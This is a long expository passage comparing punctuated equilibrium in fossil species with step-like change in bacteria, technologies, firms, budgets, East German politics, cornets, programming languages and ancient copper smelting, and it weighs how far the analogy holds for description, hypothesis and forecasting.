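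In one version of the Bak–Sneppen model, species are arranged in a circle, and each starts with a random fitness between 0 and 1. At each step, the species with the lowest fitness and its two neighbours get new random values. A new value can represent either a species evolving or another species replacing one that died out. The neighbours change too because species depend on each other, as predators depend on prey.

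Bak and Paczuski, in *Mass Extinctions vs. Uniformitarianism in Biological Evolution*, describe the result. After many steps, most species have a fitness above about 0.67. When a new value falls below that level, replacements continue nearby until every species is above it again. Bak and Paczuski call this burst an avalanche. The probability that it lasts s steps falls roughly as

s^−1.07

so an avalanche ten times as large is about a twelfth as likely. A species with high fitness may stay the same for a very long time, then change repeatedly because of its neighbours. *Self-Organization of Complex Systems* sums up the mechanism as "extinction of the least fit".

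Bak and Paczuski saw a similar pattern in the fossil record. Extinction sizes vary smoothly from small to large, which they took as a sign that small and large extinctions have a common cause. Their simulated history resembled the real one, and the lifetimes of fossil genera also seemed to follow a power law. They conceded that the extinction data were too sparse to test the exact distribution their model predicts.

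Later work weakened the evidence for criticality in extinctions. In *Models of Extinction*, Newman and Palmer found that both a power law and an exponential curve fit the sizes of extinctions. They also found that another apparent sign of criticality, a correlation between extinctions over arbitrarily long times, was probably an artefact of the analysis.

If extinctions do follow a power law, its exponent is about 2, whereas *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* puts the exponent in the Bak–Sneppen model between 1 and 1.5. This difference is large. With an exponent of 2, events of 10 to 100 units cause as much total change as events of 100 to 1,000. With an exponent of 1.07, which is within the model's range, the larger events cause about 8.5 times as much. The two exponents may also not measure the same thing, because the model's is based on replacements in a single avalanche and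 the fossil record's on families that vanish in a geological stage. The fossil record also shows mass extinctions followed by long recoveries, which the model does not produce.

The environment is the main alternative explanation. Newman and Palmer cite evidence that extinctions in different groups of marine invertebrates rose and fell together, which suggests a shared cause such as a change in climate or sea level. Mass extinctions account for only about 35% of family extinctions, so interactions between species may still explain some of the rest. A power law can't show which explanation is right, because external shocks can produce one too. Bak and Paczuski mention a model with random external shocks whose exponent is about 2, which is closer to the fossil record's exponent than their own model's is.

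The number of species in the Bak–Sneppen model never changes, so even if the model matched extinctions well, it would not explain why species change when they split. *Record dynamics of evolving metastable systems* (2020) says that whether the model shows punctuated equilibrium at all is "in the eyes of the beholder".

That paper favours another explanation, in which a system changes only when a random disturbance is larger than every earlier one. Such record-breaking disturbances become rarer with time, so the bursts of change should too. In the Bak–Sneppen model, avalanches continue at the same average rate once the system has settled down. A long series of dated events could therefore help to decide between the two explanations, even if both predict similar bursts.

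### When a stable state disappears

In a critical transition, a condition changes slowly until the system can no longer stay in its current state. Ecologists often use the example of a shallow lake, where plants can keep the water clear for years while fertiliser washes in. Beyond a certain amount of fertiliser, the water can't stay clear, and the lake soon turns murky. Reducing the fertiliser slightly won't make the water clear again, because the plants can't regrow without light.

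Loch and Huberman's technology model can behave in the same way. In the worked example, the old standard could no longer survive after year 20, no matter how few firms had switched by then.

A system close to such a transition should recover more slowly from small disturbances. The equation for fossil traits also describes small movements around any stable state. The system again covers half the distance back in 0.69/α, where α is the strength of the pull. If σ is the size of the random pushes, then

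variance = σ²/(2α)

As the stable state weakens, the recovery rate α falls towards zero. If it falls from 0.5 to 0.05 a year, the system needs 14 years instead of 1.4 to recover halfway from a disturbance, and its variance grows tenfold. In principle, an observer could notice both changes before the jump without knowing their cause.

But variance also rises when σ does. Stormier weather makes a lake fluctuate more even if the clear state is just as stable. Short records also produce false alarms. If an ecologist compares two periods with 20 independent observations each, the measured variance will at least double about 7% of the time by chance.

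Sarah Burthe and colleagues tested these warning signs in 2016 on long records of 55 kinds of marine and freshwater organisms. They counted every case with a rise in variance, a turning point in abundance or both. Only about 9% had both. More than half were false alarms, and in the rest the turning point came without a warning.

Researchers who study only known collapses will tend to overestimate how well warning signs predict them. In 2012 Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that sometimes collapsed by chance, with no weakening beforehand. When they looked only at the runs that ended in collapse, common warning signs appeared more often than they should have.

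The signs can't warn of a meteor or a rare mutation either, because neither requires the existing state to weaken first. If researchers have some idea of what is building up, they usually learn more by measuring it directly. The surveys of young East Germans recorded a collapse of belief that no general statistic could have shown.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What holds it still | What accumulates | What sets off the change | Branching? |
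|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil species | Uncertain; perhaps habitat tracking or local changes that cancel out | Nothing measured so far | Isolation in the 1972 theory; possibly a new optimum | Often |
| Proteins and languages | Little; both keep changing between splits | Nothing measured before the splits | Gene duplication; separation of communities | Yes |
| Cell size in *E. coli* | Lack of a new beneficial mutation | Nothing necessary | A rare mutation | No |
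| Citrate use in *E. coli* | No way to take in citrate when oxygen is present | Mutations that helped cells eat acetate | A DNA duplication, then extra copies | Partly; both types survived |
| Electric motors | The cost of replacing working factories | Cheaper power and better machine designs | Each factory's own decision; no national jump | No |
| Firms | Existing managers, strategy and structure | Unclear | New chief executives or major outside changes | No |
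| Performance records | The difficulty of beating the best result | Sometimes progress on another measure | A successful attempt | Not necessary |
| Nuclear power policy | A closed group of specialists | Criticism and rising costs | Court rulings, new regulators and weaker demand | No |
| Public budgets | Limited attention and friction | Sometimes unmet demands | A crisis, war or change of priorities | No |
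| East Germany | Fear, and ignorance of other people's views | Loss of belief in socialism | Soviet restraint, the open border and growing crowds | No |
| Project teams | The approach from the first meeting | Ideas and unfinished work | The midpoint before a deadline | No |

No mechanism proposed so far covers all the cases without becoming very vague. A single mechanism would have to explain why the bacteria needed to accumulate earlier mutations before they could use citrate, but not before their cells could grow larger. It would also have to explain why an industry puts off change because new equipment costs too much, and why a population does so because people don't know what their neighbours think.

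Adler (2026), in *Evolutionary Systems Thinking*, proposes that longer-lasting arrangements become more common and so shape what forms next, until a more durable one appears and reorganises the system. This very general principle may be true of nearly everything that survives, but it doesn't explain why communist rule collapsed in weeks while vocational training changed over a century.

The cases fit better into four families of mechanism.

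In a search for rare improvements, a system stays the same because nothing better has turned up yet. Models of this kind include the saddle-point model of bacteria and the reset-and-refinement model of performance records.

Threshold cascades include Kuran's account of East Germany and, probably, the breakdown of the closed circle that ran nuclear policy.

Friction helps to explain public budgets, and also why manufacturers kept steam engines that still worked.

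The evidence that change comes with branching is strongest in proteins and languages and more mixed in fossil species.

These families lead to different predictions. A long wait doesn't bring the next jump closer in a search for rare improvements, but it does under friction if unmet demands pile up. Doubling the number of attempts should roughly halve the wait for a rare improvement, while making it easier to act should result in smaller, more frequent budget changes. An honest opinion poll could start a cascade by showing people how many others agree with them.

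A single case can involve several mechanisms. The bacteria that evolved the ability to use citrate needed both earlier mutations and a rare duplication, and rising costs and political defeats hurt nuclear power at the same time. Van de Ven and Poole (1995) argue that any one theory of organisational change gives only a partial account, and that researchers who combine theories should keep them distinct. Mechanisms should also be kept distinct in the wider comparison, because calling all of these cases punctuated equilibrium hides the differences that would help to predict the next change.

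### Why the same curve can have different causes

The same equation fits the spread of a mutation through a population in a flask and the spread of electric motors, but the mutation spreads because its carriers reproduce faster, while motors spread because manufacturers decide to buy them.

Steps can also come from a simple delay. *Punctuated Evolution due to Delayed Carrying Capacity* (Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette, 2009) describes a population whose past size affects how many individuals its environment can support. Suppose a country can feed 1 million people, plus two more for every person alive 50 years earlier, and its population quickly grows to fill the available space. Starting from 1 million, the population levels off near 3 million, then near 7 million and then near 15 million. Its graph looks like a staircase, even though the example involves no rare mutations, cascades, friction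 or branching.

The same problem arises in real data on the lifetimes of fossil genera. Newman and Palmer estimate that these lifetimes follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.7 ± 0.3. Some models of interacting species produce an exponent close to that. But if a genus gains and loses species at random, at about the same rate, its number of species follows a random walk that ends at zero. This gives lifetimes with an exponent of 1.5, which is also within the range of the estimate.

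A good fit supports a theory only if rival theories would probably have fitted worse. Suppose two theories seem equally likely, and the observed curve had a 90% chance of appearing under the first and an 80% chance under the second. Finding the curve raises the probability of the first theory only from 50% to 53%. If the curve had only a 5% chance of appearing under the second theory, the probability of the first would rise to 95%.

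Experiments that vary the supposed cause are much stronger evidence. Blount's replays varied the earlier mutations, and the programming contests varied access to the leading entry. Researchers can't run an experiment on East Germany in 1989, but they can check whether the supposed cause changed before the effect, and whether places where it was stronger changed sooner. The comparison of factories near early hydroelectric plants with those farther away is a good model.

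## Where the comparison between species, technologies and institutions fails

Few of the cases outside biology involve branching, which is central to the theory about species. Jablonski classifies the evolution of species by whether change is steady or comes in bursts between stable periods, and by whether the lineage splits. All four combinations occur in the fossil record. The same classification can also cover bacteria, languages and governments.

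| | The lineage splits | The lineage does not split |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly still, with bursts | Punctuated equilibrium; perhaps the *Phacops* trilobites | *Flexicalymene*; cell size in *E. coli*; East Germany in 1989 |
| More or less continuous | Most change in Indo-European vocabulary | Phyletic gradualism; German vocational training; the national spread of electric motors |

East Germany has the same tempo as punctuated equilibrium but belongs in a different cell.

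### Successors and replacements

A parent species may live on for a long time alongside its daughter species, whereas a reformed agency usually replaces the old one. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in two in 1974, but the Commission ceased to exist. One successor regulated nuclear power and the other developed energy technology, so they were not rivals.

Gould and Eldredge explained long trends by sorting among species, which requires a population of rivals. The United States has only one Social Security system, so a historian explaining a century of rising pension spending has to look for change within it. The comparison works better for technologies and firms. Static and rotary kilns competed for decades, and one type could gain at the other's expense.

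Splitting may also make biological change last. Jablonski discusses Douglas Futuyma's explanation that a local population often evolves new features but loses them again when its members interbreed with their neighbours. If the population becomes a separate species, the interbreeding stops and the features can persist. Change would then appear concentrated at splits even if splitting did not speed it up.

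A reform lacks the protection that a new species has, because the next government can repeal it. German training certificates lasted because firms and workers had invested in them and wanted to keep them. The theory about species does not help explain that kind of persistence.

### Cornets and programming languages

Niles Eldredge collects cornets, brass instruments similar to trumpets, and has studied them much as he studied trilobites. The blog post *Cornets* (2013) describes his first attempt at a family tree, based on 17 features of 36 instruments. The tree looked more like a bush because new features appeared in many lineages at once.

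Instrument makers copied features from each other, which in biology would be like a lizard acquiring fur from a mammal. In about 1855 the Parisian maker Antoine Courtois moved the cornet's bell, the flared end of the tube, from the right of the valves to the left. British makers soon adopted the change, and by the 1860s some makers had added it to cheaper cornets that still had an older type of valve.

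In 2007 Ilya Tëmkin and Eldredge mapped the relationships among 39 cornets as a network instead of a tree. They built two trees and a network from the same data, drew the network's cross-links onto one tree, and dropped any link that the other tree didn't support. The blog post expresses doubt that anyone else could repeat this procedure, so individual links are uncertain. Duran-Nebreda and colleagues interpret the result as showing that designs mostly descended from earlier designs in the same line, but with far more borrowing than in many groups of organisms.

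They also compare a surge of new cornet designs around 1900 to the formation of new species. Copying can exaggerate such a surge. If one maker invents a feature and eight others, working in separate traditions, copy it within a year, the feature appears as nine separate inventions on a tree that doesn't allow for borrowing. The surge also followed the sudden decline of the most popular Victorian design. Makers have since revived that design, but no extinct species has returned through renewed demand.

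Programming languages raise the same difficulty. In *Modeling the Evolution of Programming Languages*, Valverde and Solé used Wikipedia's records of which languages had influenced which others to estimate how similar the languages were, then reconstructed the main lines of descent. New languages appeared in bursts linked to new technologies and new uses, and designers often made them by recombining parts of older languages. C++, for example, drew on both C and Simula, so a tree that allows each language only one parent must leave one of them out.

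This is reasonable evidence that new programming languages arrive unevenly. It is much weaker evidence for punctuated equilibrium, because a list of influences can't show how much a language changed after its release. Fortran, for example, dates from the 1950s and still gets new versions. Wikipedia's editors may also record more influences for famous languages, which would make those languages seem to have more descendants than they had.

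Some cultural family trees are still useful despite borrowing. *Does horizontal transmission invalidate cultural phylogenies?* simulated borrowing between languages and found that the right tree could still be recovered at realistic levels of borrowing. The dates of the splits were less reliable and tended to come out too recent, which is a problem for studying tempo because rates of change are calculated from those dates. Cornet makers also copied each other far more freely than speakers borrow basic words, so the result may not apply to cornets.

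Different parts of a culture can change at different tempos. *Contrasting modes of cultural evolution* compared the looms and languages of peoples who speak Kra-Dai languages, a family that includes Thai. The looms changed in bursts while the basic vocabulary changed gradually, although studies of other language families have found some bursts in vocabulary. A species' traits can also follow different patterns, but they all belong to one breeding population. A village can keep its language and adopt looms from elsewhere, so it is hard to say what the cultural counterpart of a species would be.

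### Isolation and contact

Most social versions of punctuated equilibrium leave out the isolation that the 1972 theory requires, and in some, change depends on contact. East Germans, for example, joined the marches partly because they saw others marching. PRBB's *Punctuated evolution*, an article from a research park in Barcelona, describes simulations in which more copying between people turned gradual change into bursts. With too much copying, new variants stopped spreading and change slowed.

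Archaeologists have applied the biological theory of punctuated equilibrium to a case in which change seems to have reached a whole region at once. In *Ancient technology and punctuated change*, Ben-Yosef, Liss and colleagues (2019) studied copper smelting in the Wadi Arabah, a desert valley in Israel and Jordan. They measured the copper left in slag, the waste from smelting. If the ore is equally good, less copper in the slag means more efficient smelting.

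| Period | Average copper in slag |
|---|---|
| Around 1140 BCE | 1.65% |
| Around 1000 BCE | 1.03% |
| After about 925 BCE | 0.51% |

Ben-Yosef and colleagues call the last fall a "leap". It occurred at two smelting centres about 105 kilometres apart, where results also became much more consistent. They link it to a military campaign by the Egyptian pharaoh Shoshenq I, which disrupted the industry and gave local smelters a chance to adopt foreign techniques.

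The evidence for rapid improvement is good, but the new technique did not develop in an isolated group, and there is no sign that the old one survived beside it. There was also little stasis beforehand. The copper left in the slag fell by 0.62 percentage points during the slower improvement before 925 BCE and by 0.52 points during the leap, although the leap was larger in proportion. Calling this punctuated equilibrium adds little to calling it a slow improvement followed by a fast one.

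Levinthal (1998), in *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, uses the biology better because he keeps both branching and a form of isolation. He argues that the critical event is the use of an existing technology in a new market, which he treats as speciation. The technology may hardly change at first, but the new customers judge it by different standards and may have more money to spend on it, so a new form can develop. That form may later spread to other markets and displace older technologies. Levinthal applies this to wireless communication, from Heinrich Hertz's laboratory experiments to modern wireless telephones.

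A separate market can help a new technology, as ships helped wireless. No telegraph cable could reach a ship at sea, so a wireless set was worth having there even if it was slower and less reliable than a cable. On land, where cables already worked well, the same set would have been hard to sell.

Among the social versions of punctuated equilibrium, a technology's move into a new market is the closest match to the 1972 theory, because the old use can survive and the new market corresponds to an isolated habitat. The idea can be tested by comparing how fast a technology improves after entering a new market with how fast it improves in its original market over the same years. We can't tell from the history of wireless how often technologies develop this way. Markets are also less separate than species, because engineers can carry improvements back to the original market.

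### People can see a jump coming

Natural selection can't favour a mutation because it will be useful later, but engineers can work for years on something that nobody can yet use or sell. The PRBB article gives the example of personal computers, which Xerox researchers had built years before Apple made them popular. It therefore makes sense to look for deliberate preparation during quiet periods in the history of a technology, but not in that of a species.

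Foresight can also make technologies and institutions change more gradually or more suddenly, whereas a species can't anticipate a change in the climate. If a legislature passes a law that bans a product in five years' time, manufacturers may adapt gradually over that period, so a researcher would see a sudden change in the law but a gradual one in sales. Expectations can also have the opposite effect, as when depositors who fear that a bank will fail all withdraw their money at once.

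The political scientist David Prindle objected in 2012 that his field had imported a theory with no place for human choice. Shockley (2017), in *Policy Entrepreneurship and Policy Change*, quotes Prindle describing punctuated equilibrium as a mechanical model, "foreign to any sort of agency". Baumgartner and Jones based their version on political struggle, but Prindle thought they never explained how such a model could turn people's choices into mechanical outcomes without losing the symbols and emotions that shape those choices.

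Shockley replies that both theories mainly describe how change happens and leave others to explain its causes. He proposes that the missing cause is policy entrepreneurs, people who invest effort in changing how others see an issue. But neither theory is purely descriptive. Although Gould insisted in later work that the biological theory made no new claim about how species form, the 1972 paper took its predictions from Mayr's account of small populations. Baumgartner and Jones also explain change in policy by limited attention and friction.

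Prindle's objection is strongest against the budget studies, whose only evidence is the distribution of thousands of changes, not decisions by particular people. It is weaker against the history of nuclear power, in which critics chose to take their case to the courts and won.

### What counts as sudden

Aguirre and colleagues note that "rapid" speciation may take a few hundred thousand years, roughly as long as our species has existed. In a study of budgets, a sudden change takes one year.

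Gould dealt with differences in timescale by defining a punctuation relative to the stasis that follows it. Supporters of the theory usually put the formation of a species at one or two per cent of its lifespan. By that standard, a reform that lasts 50 years would have to take between six months and a year to count as a punctuation. The change in copper smelting in the Wadi Arabah probably wouldn't qualify. Ben-Yosef and colleagues date the new technique to about 925–830 BCE, so if the transition took 20 years, it lasted about a fifth as long as the period that followed. The definition also can't be applied to a recent reform, because nobody knows how long it will last.

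Even when the proportions match, the number of steps may differ. A species forms over thousands of generations, but Congress greatly increased Social Security benefits in 1950 with a single law. In biology, a change that large in one step would be closer to Goldschmidt's "hopeful monsters" than to anything Eldredge and Gould proposed. In this respect, a reform that took effect through hundreds of small decisions over several years would resemble punctuated equilibrium more closely than the largest jumps in the budget data do.

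### The dispute over the name

Jablonski complains that punctuated equilibrium has become a "blanket term" for sudden change in anything from biology to education policy. He wants biologists to restore its original meaning, a pattern in species' physical form over geological time. According to Shockley, Gould kept to a similar rule and preferred "punctuational change" for other levels and for the general pattern.

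Prindle (2016), in *Stephen Jay Gould as a political theorist*, argues that political scientists broke Gould's rules for using his concept. Gould's work requires researchers to show that the punctuated pattern is dominant, as the theory claims, and this is especially hard because examples are not enough. Baumgartner and Jones's eight policy histories can't establish dominance, but a complete set of budget programmes could if researchers examined each one separately.

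Gould nevertheless welcomed wider use of the idea. In *The Structure of Evolutionary Theory* (2002), which Shockley quotes, he hoped that researchers would move beyond metaphor by finding causal connections between punctuations at different levels. He also suspected that the pattern was common because of some general property of systems whose interacting parts reproduce themselves through time.

A comparison is more than a metaphor if the same kind of cause operates in both cases and researchers can check for it separately in each. Larger cells appeared in Lenski's flasks only after a rare mutation, and some laboratory records may be broken only after a rare discovery, so that comparison might qualify. Trilobites and East German protesters have no known cause in common. Budgets and temperature records show the pattern even though they don't reproduce themselves. The political scientist Paul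 Cairney writes in *What is ‘Evolution’?* (2013) that much of the social sciences' use of natural science rests on little more than metaphor, though often a very useful one.

Duran-Nebreda and colleagues, including Eldredge, prefer to call the step-like pattern "punctuated evolution", partly because they fear that using "punctuated equilibrium" as a loose metaphor will restart old arguments. The new name removes the worst confusion by separating the pattern from the formation of species.

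But the new term also implies a cause, feedback between levels. The group's members told PRBB that they wanted a term that did not suggest an external shock, as the old one did. A budget that jumps because a war has started fits the pattern, but may not have the cause that the new term implies. "Punctuated pattern" is a safer term for the shape alone because it implies less.

### Description, hypothesis or forecast

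The comparison works as a description if researchers state what they measured and check the result against what chance would produce. It has been more valuable as a source of hypotheses. Linguists would probably not have looked for bursts of new vocabulary when languages split without the example of species, and Levinthal's account of new markets came directly from biology. A hypothesis can be useful even if the analogy behind it is poor, because researchers still have to test it.

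The punctuated pattern is of limited use for forecasting, as climate policy shows. Duran-Nebreda and colleagues expect societies to respond to climate change with a rapid shift, because feedback keeps policies from changing while outside pressure grows. They suggest specific causes, such as economies of scale in electricity generation and electric transport, and they urge people to act. Those causes are worth studying, but the punctuated pattern by itself doesn't indicate when the shift would happen or what it would consist of. Pressure could lead to cleaner energy, or to geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which Duran-Nebreda and colleagues consider risky. Policy could also change through a long series of modest laws, as German training did, or hardly change at all.

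A government that relied on the analogy might put off cutting emissions until the sudden shift it expects. Suppose a country emits 100 units of carbon dioxide a year. If it cuts emissions by 4% a year from now on, it will emit about 1,690 units over 30 years. If it waits 15 years for the shift and then cuts them by 15% a year, it will emit about 2,020 units, or 19% more. If the shift never comes, it will emit 3,000. Much of the carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so faster cuts later don't make up for the delay.

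A better forecast would start from the possible causes of the shift. According to the PRBB article, predicting whether people will adopt a technology requires knowing how useful it has to be before they accept it, how much reliable information they need, and how many adopters would set off a wider change. Researchers could try to measure all three for electric cars by studying buyers, and the fossil record would not help them do it.
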